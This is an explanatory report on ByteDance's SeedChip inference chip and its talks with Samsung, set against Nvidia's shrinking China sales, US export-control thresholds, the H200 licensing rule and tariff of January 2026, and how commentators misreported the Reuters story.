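# ByteDance's SeedChip plan and Nvidia's China business

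## Background on AI chips, ByteDance and Nvidia

According to a Reuters report of February 2026, SeedChip is the codename of an AI chip that ByteDance was developing for its own use. ByteDance is the Chinese internet company behind the short-video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. It has been a large customer of Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips. When the report appeared, Nvidia was trying to rebuild its AI chip sales in China, after US export controls and pressure from the Chinese government had cut them to almost nothing.

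### AI chips, and why companies design their own

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. An ordinary computer's central processor handles only a few of these steps at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first sold for video games, have thousands of small cores that do these steps in parallel, and this turned out to suit neural networks very well.

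Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, from data. Inference means running the trained model to answer users' requests. One chip can often do both, but the demands differ. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months and then stops, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the product. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explains that training needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, while for inference the speed of the memory often matters more. A chip with much slower arithmetic than the best can therefore still be useful for inference, which makes inference a natural starting point for a newcomer. Inference is also a large market. Nvidia estimated that it accounted for about 40% of the company's data centre revenue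 in the year to January 2024.

An in-house chip is one that a company designs, alone or with a partner, mainly for its own workloads. The standard example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google began using in its data centres in 2015. The first version did only inference, but later ones also train models. McGuire estimates that Google made around three million TPUs in 2025, with combined computing power equal to about 34% of that of all the AI chips Nvidia made that year. The percentage is approximate because he had to assume a mix of older and newer TPUs. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* for the year to January 2025 lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, but not ByteDance, as cloud companies with their own chip design teams.

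Companies design their own AI chips partly to save money. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025, so about 27 cents of every dollar customers paid covered the cost of the product. A company that buys chips by the hundred thousand can hope to keep some of the other 73 cents. It also knows which models it will run, so it can leave out circuits those models don't need. Chinese companies have a further motive, since their supply of Nvidia chips depends on decisions by the US government.

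However, a company that designs its own chip has to pay for the design long before the first chip works, and it gives up Nvidia's software. Millions of developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and more than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software. The company has to build its own version of that software, which is less work for a few stable inference workloads than for a research team that changes its methods every month. Google still buys Nvidia GPUs even though it has its own chips, called TPUs.

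Nvidia and Google design AI chips but don't own factories that make them. They rely on foundries, companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. At tape-out, the designers send the finished design to the foundry for a first production run. Samples come back months later, and if engineers find serious faults, they must correct the design and tape out again before mass production can begin. Most accelerators for large models also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A company with a good design may still be unable to get a foundry slot or enough memory.

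### ByteDance as a user of chips

ByteDance runs AI on a scale that could justify the expense of developing its own chip. Douyin's recommendation models choose videos for hundreds of millions of people, and Doubao is among the most widely used chatbots in China. Every recommendation and chatbot reply requires inference. The Seed team, which ByteDance set up in 2023, develops the models behind Doubao, and the chip's codename presumably comes from the team's name. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells other companies computing power and access to the models.

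ByteDance has continued to seek Nvidia chips. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator in China, ByteDance and Alibaba promptly asked Nvidia about large orders, according to Reuters sources quoted in Techzine's *ByteDance and Alibaba want Nvidia H200 chips after green light*. Those sources considered Chinese chips better suited to inference than to training. If they were right, ByteDance could have reason to design its own inference chip and try to buy H200s for training in the same few months.

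### Nvidia's sales in China, 2022 to 2025

Customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.1 billion, or 26%, of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2022, which ended in late January 2022. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. In October the government introduced general controls which, in McGuire's summary, barred any AI chip at least as capable as the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept most of the originals' arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips. Link speed was one of the criteria in the first rules.

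New rules in October 2023 closed that route. They covered the A800, the H800 and even a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and they applied to companies with headquarters in China wherever those companies took delivery. The rules classify chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

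TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. Multiplying by bit length, the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting speeds at a different precision. For example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. So does a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small advanced chips.

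Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and H200 but is much slower at arithmetic. The 2023 thresholds did not count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia had less reason to cut it, and the H20 was better at inference than its TPP would suggest. Sales took time to recover. China's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue fell from 19% in fiscal 2023 to 14% in fiscal 2024, and was in the mid-single digits in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, just after the new rules.

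The table shows China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming cards and other products as well as AI chips. In late 2025, Nvidia began counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing address. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 restates earlier years on the new basis. Figures from the two methods are not directly comparable. For fiscal 2024, the only year with figures on both, the new method adds $2 billion to the China total.

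| Period | Basis | China revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | Billing address | $7.1bn | 26% |
| Fiscal 2023 | Billing address | $5.8bn | 21% |
| Fiscal 2024 | Billing address | $10.3bn | 17% |
| Fiscal 2024 | Headquarters | $12.3bn | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | Headquarters | $25.0bn | 19% |
| Six months to July 2025 | Headquarters | $13.6bn | 15% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | Headquarters | $3.0bn | 5% |

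Until 2025, the controls had reduced China's share of Nvidia's revenue but not Nvidia's sales there. Revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, but the share barely moved because sales elsewhere grew just as fast. Fortune (2025) reported in February of that year that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told investors that China sales had halved since the controls, to about 15% of revenue. Sales in dollars had risen, so the remark makes sense only if he meant the share.

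Nvidia's China business began to collapse on 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that the H20 too now required a licence for China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. In August the government licensed some H20 shipments to some Chinese customers. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but by November they had published no regulation requiring this. Nvidia said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but left these shipments out of its forecast, Fortune (2025) reported.

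That caution proved right, as actual H20 revenue under the licences came to about $50 million. By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government, which had barred state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. According to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, Nvidia attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger competition within China. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia said its data centre chip sales to China were essentially nil that quarter and that it expected no change in the next. The $3.0 billion that Chinese customers spent during the quarter therefore presumably went on gaming cards, networking equipment and hardware for use outside the country.

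The Chinese government's reasons for turning away chips that its companies wanted are disputed. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get permission for something better than the H20, because Chinese factories could not come close to meeting demand. That shortage is also central to his argument for keeping the controls. The other explanation is industrial policy, since Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, loses a sale whenever a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip. Both motives may have played a part, but a government that was bargaining would let in a stronger chip, while one that was protecting its own chipmakers would have more reason to keep it out.

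Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. In a filing that August, which Fortune (2025) quoted, Nvidia warned that if it could not create a competitive data centre product that the US government would approve, it would "effectively be foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

### The H200

The H200 was already two years old when it reopened the question. Nvidia (2023) announced it in November 2023 as the last major step in the Hopper generation, and had since moved on to the newer Blackwell generation. The H200's main improvement over the H100 is its memory. It has 141 gigabytes of HBM3e, a fast type of HBM, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, nearly twice the H100's capacity and 1.4 times its bandwidth.

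Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, occupies 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H200. At 4.8 terabytes per second, one full read takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits a single user to roughly 70 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators can serve many users during the same read, so arithmetic speed and memory capacity also matter.

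The H200's TPP is far above the export-control threshold. *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*, an article by Ann Cao in the South China Morning Post, gives a figure of 15,832 from the brokerage Bernstein, which matches a calculation from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but the chip reaches that rate only by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data. The export rules don't count that speedup, so the calculation uses half the advertised rate, 989.5, and multiplies it by the bit length, 16, to get 15,832.

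The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. McGuire puts it at nine times more than the permitted maximum, presumably measuring from the 1,600 level that applies to densely built chips. He also says the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, which implies a TPP of less than about 2,640 for the older export chip. Techzine reports that Reuters put the figure at almost six times. By either estimate, the gap is widest in arithmetic, which training relies on most heavily, so the H200 offered Chinese companies much more computing power for training than the H20 had.

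Nvidia had hoped to sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, but President Trump declined to allow it. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. McGuire writes that it did so partly because officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had, and was the most powerful AI chip the US government had ever agreed to let into China.

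## What Reuters reported in February 2026 and how commentators read it

Reuters published its account of ByteDance's chip on 11 February 2026, two months after the US government agreed to license the H200. *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) described an inference chip codenamed SeedChip, talks with Samsung Electronics about making it, and a target of at least 100,000 chips that year. ByteDance disputed the report, and nobody supported it on the record. Other outlets retold the story within hours, often with changes that made the plan look larger or more settled than it was.

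### The claims and their sources

Mo and colleagues relied on four unnamed people. Two described the chip project, a third supported the production target, and the fourth had heard about a staff meeting in January.

| Claim | Source given by Reuters |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks with Samsung to manufacture it | Two people |
| ByteDance aims to receive samples by the end of March 2026 | The same two people |
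| It plans to make at least 100,000 of the chips, for inference, in 2026 | One of those two and another person |
| It wants to raise production gradually to as many as 350,000 | One source |
| The talks with Samsung include access to memory chips | One source |
| It plans to spend over 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI procurement in 2026, more than half of it on Nvidia chips and the in-house chip together | One source |
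| An executive told staff that ByteDance's AI models lagged behind the global leaders | A fourth person, briefed on the meeting |

The evidence that the chip and the talks exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figures that matter most to Nvidia. Mo and colleagues attribute the rise to 350,000 chips, the memory supply and the budget each to "one of the sources", so all three claims may come from the same person. They gave no source for the codename or for their statement that ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest in 2022. They also gave no details of the chip's speed, price or manufacturing process, and did not report a signed contract.

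A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters in a statement that the information about the in-house chip project was inaccurate, but didn't elaborate. Samsung declined to comment. The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* treats the statement as a denial of the project, but the spokesperson may have objected only to a number or to the account of Samsung's role. Reuters paraphrased the statement, so readers can't check its exact wording. TechRound, a British business site, later put quotation marks around the paraphrase.

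A denial of the whole project would be hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. In June 2024 Fortune (2024) cited a person familiar with talks between ByteDance and the US chip designer Broadcom about a purpose-built 5-nanometre AI chip. The same person said Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. Reuters reported that month that the two companies were working on an advanced AI processor and planned to have TSMC manufacture it. According to The American Bazaar, the South China Morning Post later described a ByteDance chip design unit of around 1,000 people and said it had made progress in the tape-out of a processor that matched Nvidia's H20 at a lower cost. Mo and colleagues did not mention this processor, but if it was SeedChip, samples in March would have been the natural next step.

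### How retellings changed the report

Commentators changed the 350,000 figure most often, by adding a timeframe. Reuters' source said ByteDance was looking to "progressively ramp production to up to 350,000 units", but gave no date. An unsigned summary for investors, *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba*, gives "this year" as the time for reaching 350,000. Another, *ByteDance Eyes 100,000 Samsung-Made AI Chips, Secures Scarce Memory Supply*, also puts the whole increase within the year. MEXC's *Samsung Stock Surges as CTO Claims HBM4 Victory Over Rivals* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange reposted from Blockonomi, gives a range of 100,000 to 350,000 chips in 2026. Readers of any of these would think ByteDance might make three and a half times the reported minimum in its first year.

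Malik (2026), in *Nvidia's Loss Is Samsung's Gain*, and Bork, in *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung*, turned the 350,000 figure into a yearly rate. That is a reasonable guess at what "ramp production" means, but Reuters gave no period, and the source may have meant a total for the whole programme. At a yearly rate, three years of full output would come to more than a million chips. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, wrote 356,000 instead of 350,000, probably a typo. TechRound then printed both numbers in the same article, crediting one to Reuters and the other to SamMobile, the site about Samsung products that had published Shaik's piece.

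Commentators often described the talks with Samsung as an agreement. The title of one of the investor summaries has ByteDance securing a "pact", although its first sentence mentions only talks. Malik wrote that ByteDance "is partnering" with Samsung, and Shaik added ByteDance to a list of companies seeking Samsung's newest manufacturing process, alongside Tesla, Apple and AMD. Bork went further, writing that ByteDance had reportedly ordered at least 100,000 chips and that production would begin as early as March, whereas Reuters reported only that samples would arrive then. The English version of his article is an AI translation, which may explain some of these differences. In *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*, a post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, Nenni described the H200s that ByteDance hoped to buy as "significant orders placed".

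Talks are much less binding than an order in this business, because a customer in talks can still change foundries. ByteDance had apparently done that once already, since its 2024 plan named TSMC.

Two commentators misreported the budget in opposite ways. Reuters' source said Nvidia chips and the in-house chip would together account for more than half of the 160 billion yuan. The newsletter asiabits assigned more than half to Nvidia hardware alone, while Bork assigned around half to developing ByteDance's own chip. Earlier reports make Bork's version very unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarised a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion on H200s in 2026. If that plan still held in February, Nvidia would receive over 60% of a 160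 billion yuan budget. The asiabits version may be close to the truth, even though Reuters didn't report it.

The Financial Times had already reported the total, a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital spending in 2026, up from 150 billion in 2025, as TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B* noted. That report mentioned a first order of 20,000 H200s, which looks like a trial order. It can't have been the whole of a 100 billion yuan plan, because each chip would then have cost 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.

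Some retellings also added technical details. Reuters wrote that the Samsung talks covered "memory chip supplies", which several writers took to mean high-bandwidth memory. They may well be right, but servers also use large amounts of ordinary memory. *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact* describes a 5-nanometre chip, which Reuters did not mention. ByteDance and Broadcom discussed such a chip in 2024, and the detail presumably came from coverage of those talks.

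Brevity doesn't excuse the errors, since TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, reported the story accurately in two short paragraphs. It did not present the talks as a finished deal, and it said output would rise to 350,000 "over time". The Asia Business Daily's *China's ByteDance Developing In‑House AI Chip, In Talks with Samsung Electronics* was also accurate, including on the joint share of the budget.

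### The case that Nvidia would lose

Most of the commentary that week was market news, much of it unsigned, such as AllMind's *ByteDance reportedly working with Samsung on AI chip amid US curbs*. Sen (2026) summarized the Reuters story in *China's ByteDance In Talks With Samsung To Manufacture AI Chips*, and Nenni's forum post offered no analysis of his own. None of these articles quotes a named analyst on the project. Bork cites "market observers" and "insiders" but doesn't identify them. The interpretations that follow are therefore mostly journalists' inferences from the Reuters report, and readers can check them against the facts in it.

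Yuvraj Malik made the most direct case that the chip was bad for Nvidia. His article for Stocktwits, a social network for retail investors, appeared on Asianet Newsable as *Nvidia’s Loss Is Samsung’s Gain* (2026) on the day of the Reuters report. Malik argued that Nvidia, which was still waiting for approval to resume H200 sales, could find its China business harder to rebuild if large Chinese technology companies developed advanced chips in the meantime. *ByteDance Eyes 100,000 Samsung-Made AI Chips, Secures Scarce Memory Supply* makes a similar argument, but only if more Chinese companies copy ByteDance. Bork opened his article with the risk that Nvidia would lose a major customer, but by the end he expected the new chip to supplement Nvidia's chips rather than replace them for now.

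Whether Nvidia would lose sales depended on what was limiting ByteDance's purchases. If ByteDance could buy as many H200s as it wanted, every SeedChip that ranked videos for Douyin or answered questions for Doubao would reduce its need for Nvidia's chips. But if the two governments let in fewer H200s than ByteDance wanted, it would probably buy all it could get and use SeedChip to fill part of the gap. In February 2026, government permission limited ByteDance's purchases more than its demand did. The threat to Nvidia would grow if the Chinese market later reopened fully and ByteDance by then had a working chip and good software for it.

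ByteDance also planned to spend more on Nvidia chips than in 2025, which suggests that it did not want to leave Nvidia. Malik's argument is much weaker as a forecast for 2026, but it is still sound for the long run, because Nvidia has to win back each inference workload that moves to an in-house chip.

Investors didn't treat the report as bad news for Nvidia. Its shares rose by less than 1% on 11 February, while the S&P 500 barely moved, according to Stock News' *US Markets Edge Lower as Micron Technology Surges*. Malik said retail investors on Stocktwits had been "bearish" about Nvidia for the previous two days, but most of that time came before the Reuters report. The share price is weak evidence either way, because Nvidia had already told investors to expect essentially no data centre chip sales in China.

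### Insurance against blocked supply

Mo and colleagues gave a simpler motive, that ByteDance wanted to secure a supply of advanced processors. They added that US export controls had made in-house chips more urgent for Chinese technology companies. Bork described a fear in China that the US government, which sometimes approves Nvidia chips and sometimes bans them, could cut off supply unpredictably. *ByteDance Accelerates Custom Silicon Ambitions in Strategic Talks with Samsung* (2026), an unsigned article on the AI news site Creati.ai, calls the chip a strategic necessity for the same reason.

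The events of 2025 support this view, since the US government and then the Chinese government blocked H20 sales. A company in that position could want its own chip, even one slower than Nvidia's, because the chip would be most valuable when Nvidia couldn't deliver. This also explains why ByteDance would plan both large H200 purchases and an in-house chip, since a company that only wanted to replace Nvidia would have less reason to raise its Nvidia budget.

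However, SeedChip would only partly protect ByteDance from a US cut-off. An inference chip is of little use for training new models. *ByteDance Accelerates Custom Silicon Ambitions* acknowledges that Samsung also has to comply with US export rules. A US government determined to stop ByteDance could therefore put pressure on Samsung as well as Nvidia. Chips from Huawei or Cambricon, which Bork expected ByteDance to use more for inference, would be safer from a US cut-off, but they were in short supply.

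ByteDance also had a stockpile. Bork writes that by the end of 2025 it had bought almost 120,000 A100, A800 and H800 accelerators, and almost a million H20s and other less powerful Nvidia chips, but he doesn't give a source. If his figures are roughly right, ByteDance could have kept its existing services running for some time without new deliveries, and would have needed SeedChip mainly to expand.

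### Samsung's memory as the real prize

Adnan Farooqui (2026), in *Would you like some (semiconductor) wafers with that?*, published on SamMobile on 17 February, thought the chip might be a way for ByteDance to secure memory chips during a worldwide shortage. Samsung makes memory and also runs a foundry, so it can promise memory to a customer on condition that the customer gives the foundry some business. Farooqui pointed to speculation in South Korea that ByteDance was interested in Samsung's foundry only to secure memory.

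Shaik, writing on the same site five days earlier, described the bargaining from ByteDance's side. Samsung was eager for foundry customers, so ByteDance could use its chip order to ask for memory. The two accounts are compatible but differ on who was in the stronger position. It was probably Samsung, which could sell its memory to almost anyone in a severe shortage. asiabits likewise considered memory the main gain for ByteDance, and The Decoder thought it made the deal especially interesting.

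There was good evidence for the shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were the only major producers of the memory that AI accelerators use. On the day of the Reuters report, Samsung's technology chief, Jaihyuk Song, predicted that the shortage would last through 2026 and 2027, according to MEXC. Micron's shares rose nearly 10% that day.

There is less evidence that memory was ByteDance's real aim. Any company ordering an AI chip has to find memory for it, so talks with a foundry that also sells memory would cover both. To support his theory, Farooqui would need evidence that ByteDance had asked for more memory than its own chips required, perhaps for its other servers. Neither he nor Reuters offered any. Reuters' source said only that access to memory made the deal particularly attractive. There is another plausible reason for choosing Samsung. TSMC, the obvious alternative, was running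 at full capacity on orders from Apple, Nvidia and AMD, according to *ByteDance Accelerates Custom Silicon Ambitions*.

Malik's headline presented Samsung as gaining what Nvidia lost, and Samsung's shares closed 1.21% higher on 11 February. They had fallen early in the session but were up 0.9% by 1:32 p.m. in Seoul, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Kia Rally Together... Samsung Electronics Also Turns Higher* reported. But South Korea's main share index also rose, by 1%, and Financial News' *KOSPI closes up 1% at 5,350 level* (2026) did not mention ByteDance in its market report.

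MEXC attributed Samsung's recovery to Song's announcement that mass production of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, would start that month. That explanation fits the 1.83% fall in SK Hynix's shares better than a foundry order from ByteDance would, because SK Hynix is Samsung's main rival in HBM. Samsung's shares rose again the next day, and The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Breaks Through 5,400 Points on U.S.-Led Semiconductor Rally* (2026) attributed the market's rise to the rally in US chip shares, especially Micron's.

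Nvidia was the first customer for Samsung's HBM4. Samsung therefore stood to gain from Nvidia's success as well as ByteDance's, and any HBM it promised to ByteDance would come out of a supply that Nvidia also wanted.

### Catching up with Alibaba and Baidu

ByteDance was later to in-house chips than its Chinese rivals. Mo and colleagues noted that it had yet to launch one, while Alibaba had unveiled its Zhenwu chip in January and Baidu was selling chips to other companies and preparing to take its chip unit, Kunlunxin, public. TechRound asked whether ByteDance could catch up. *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba* describes the project as competing with Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E and as part of a push by Chinese companies for market share.

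ByteDance was behind, but comparing it with Baidu can be misleading because Baidu sells chips, so it needs outside customers and software they can use. Reuters described SeedChip as a chip for ByteDance's own AI workloads and mentioned no plan to sell it. ByteDance could succeed without taking customers from Alibaba or Baidu if the chip ran Doubao and Douyin more cheaply than the alternatives.

ByteDance also had more experience with chips than its lack of a launched product suggests. Its design unit had around 1,000 people, and it had run Broadcom's AI processor in its data centres.

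The January staff meeting is weaker evidence of a race in chips, because Zhao Qi, the executive who oversees Doubao, was talking about models. Zhao acknowledged that ByteDance's models lagged behind those of global leaders such as OpenAI, and promised continued support for AI development. An inference chip could make the models cheaper to run, letting ByteDance offer them to more people, but it would do little to make them more capable.

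### Doubts about the plan

Hardly anyone argued that the plan was too uncertain to matter. *ByteDance Accelerates Custom Silicon Ambitions in Strategic Talks with Samsung* comes closest. It lists three obstacles: ByteDance's lack of a track record in hardware, Samsung's yields (the share of working chips on each silicon wafer), and the work of moving ByteDance's software from Nvidia's CUDA to the new chip, which it calls a monumental task. Yet it describes 350,000 working chips as a potential turning point for ByteDance and dismisses the company's denial as standard practice during negotiations.

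The schedule gives a stronger reason for doubt. Samples at the end of March would have left nine months to test the chip, prepare the software and manufacture at least 100,000 units. That might have been possible if the first samples worked, but a serious fault would have meant another tape-out and months of delay. ByteDance also had no reported contract with Samsung, and its earlier plan to use TSMC had not led to a chip launch. By June 2026 Qualcomm, the US company best known for smartphone chips, was in talks to design custom AI chips for ByteDance, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026).

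## How H200 sales to China were being approved by February 2026

When Reuters reported the SeedChip plan on 11 February 2026, ByteDance had provisional permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's H200, but no public report showed final permission from either. An order needed a US export licence, a test in a US laboratory, payment of a 25% US tariff, approval from Chinese ministries and clearance by Chinese customs. The US had introduced the test requirement and the tariff less than a month earlier.

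### Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025

President Trump announced the new policy on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that he had informed Chinese president Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The US government would take 25% of the sales, up from the 15% it had proposed in August. Trump offered the same arrangement to the US chipmakers AMD and Intel, and excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. He set no limit on the number of H200s and left the conditions to the Commerce Department.

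The announcement followed a trade truce Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October. As part of the truce, the US government postponed for a year a rule barring shipments of US technology to thousands of Chinese companies (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes the H200 decision as a diplomatic victory for China and a further exchange of "rare earths for chips". China dominates the supply of rare earths, which are metals that manufacturers need for magnets and batteries.

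Nvidia still needed a licence to ship H200s to China after Trump's post. Until mid-January, the formal policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to refuse such licences by default.

### What the January rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the formal change on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under which BIS can still deny an application. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

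The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the US. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. BIS presumably set them with the rule's other example in mind, AMD's more powerful MI325X. Weaker chips also qualify, which resolved an inconsistency that Reuters' *Alibaba, ByteDance Eager for H200 Chips* (2025) had pointed out in December, when Trump's announcement seemed to allow exports of the H200 while the older A100 and H100 remained restricted.

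The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from any other country, and for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could not use the new policy to ship it directly from there to China. ByteDance also could not use the policy to equip a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

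The rule also limits China and Macau to half as many H200s as Nvidia has shipped to customers for use in the US. The rule's introduction states this limit in shipments and the regulation itself states it in total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that around two million H200s have been sold in the US, which would put the limit for China at about one million. The limit would rise only if US customers bought more H200s, and the chip is ageing. Sources told Reuters in December that Chinese companies had asked for more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock at the time.

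Nvidia also had to show that sales to China would not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users. Sales from existing stock would meet these conditions with little difficulty, but new production would be harder to justify because Nvidia was making very few H200s and giving most of its capacity to Blackwell and Rubin.

An independent laboratory then had to check every shipment before it left the US. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the US, have no financial stake in the seller or buyer, and do the work on US soil. It could choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. It had to confirm the specifications in Nvidia's application, including TPP, memory bandwidth and the speed of the chip's links to other chips. BIS could withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and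 an exporter using that laboratory would have to find another before the easier review applied again.

The conditions on buyers were especially demanding for ByteDance because its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells computing power to other companies. Nvidia had to give BIS ByteDance's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the checks a company makes on who its customers are. Nvidia also had to list the intended cloud customers who would use the H200s remotely from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. No military user could have access to the chips, even over the internet. Without BIS's agreement, ByteDance could not give the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this condition would also stop Alibaba, which has a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models, from publishing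 those of any model trained on H200s.

The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, sends an application and proposed conditions to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, a former Commerce official explained in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*. Once they agree, Commerce may ask the applicant whether it can accept the conditions. If the applicant wants changes, the proposal goes back to the departments.

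### How the US government planned to collect its 25%

The US Constitution bans taxes on exports, and legal experts questioned whether Trump could take a share of sales to China. To avoid this problem, the government taxed the chips when they entered the US. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which Trump signed on 14 January, imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips from the next day.

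*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Mayer Brown, gives the technical criteria for the tariff. A chip is subject to it if its TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both criteria, while the H100, which has slower memory, does not. A second range covers AMD's MI325X.

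Chips for US data centres, research, startups, consumer products, public bodies and several other uses are exempt. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the US on their way to foreign buyers. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation forbids this. If US customs valued an H200 at its reported sale price of $27,000, the tariff would be $6,750.

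The tariff would raise nothing if Nvidia could ship the chips directly from Taiwan to China, so the plan depended on BIS's requirement to test them in the US. Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026) describes this detour, and The Standard reports that many people saw the test as a way to collect the money. The rule's text gives this view some support. In December a White House official had described a security review by US officials, but the rule requires only that a private laboratory confirm a sample's specifications. The test would also detect a chip more powerful than the licence allowed, but a US laboratory could presumably have done this in Taiwan.

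### Permission from the Chinese government

On 10 December, two days after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials called in companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which owns WeChat, and asked how many H200s they needed. The Information's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the meetings. According to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the meetings.

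The regulators were considering two restrictions. One would limit a company's Nvidia purchases in proportion to its existing and planned purchases of Chinese chips. The other would keep H200s out of sensitive sectors such as finance and energy. If they adopted either, they would tell companies through "window guidance", which is informal instruction rather than a published rule. The full US conditions are public, but most of what is known about the Chinese ones comes from unnamed sources.

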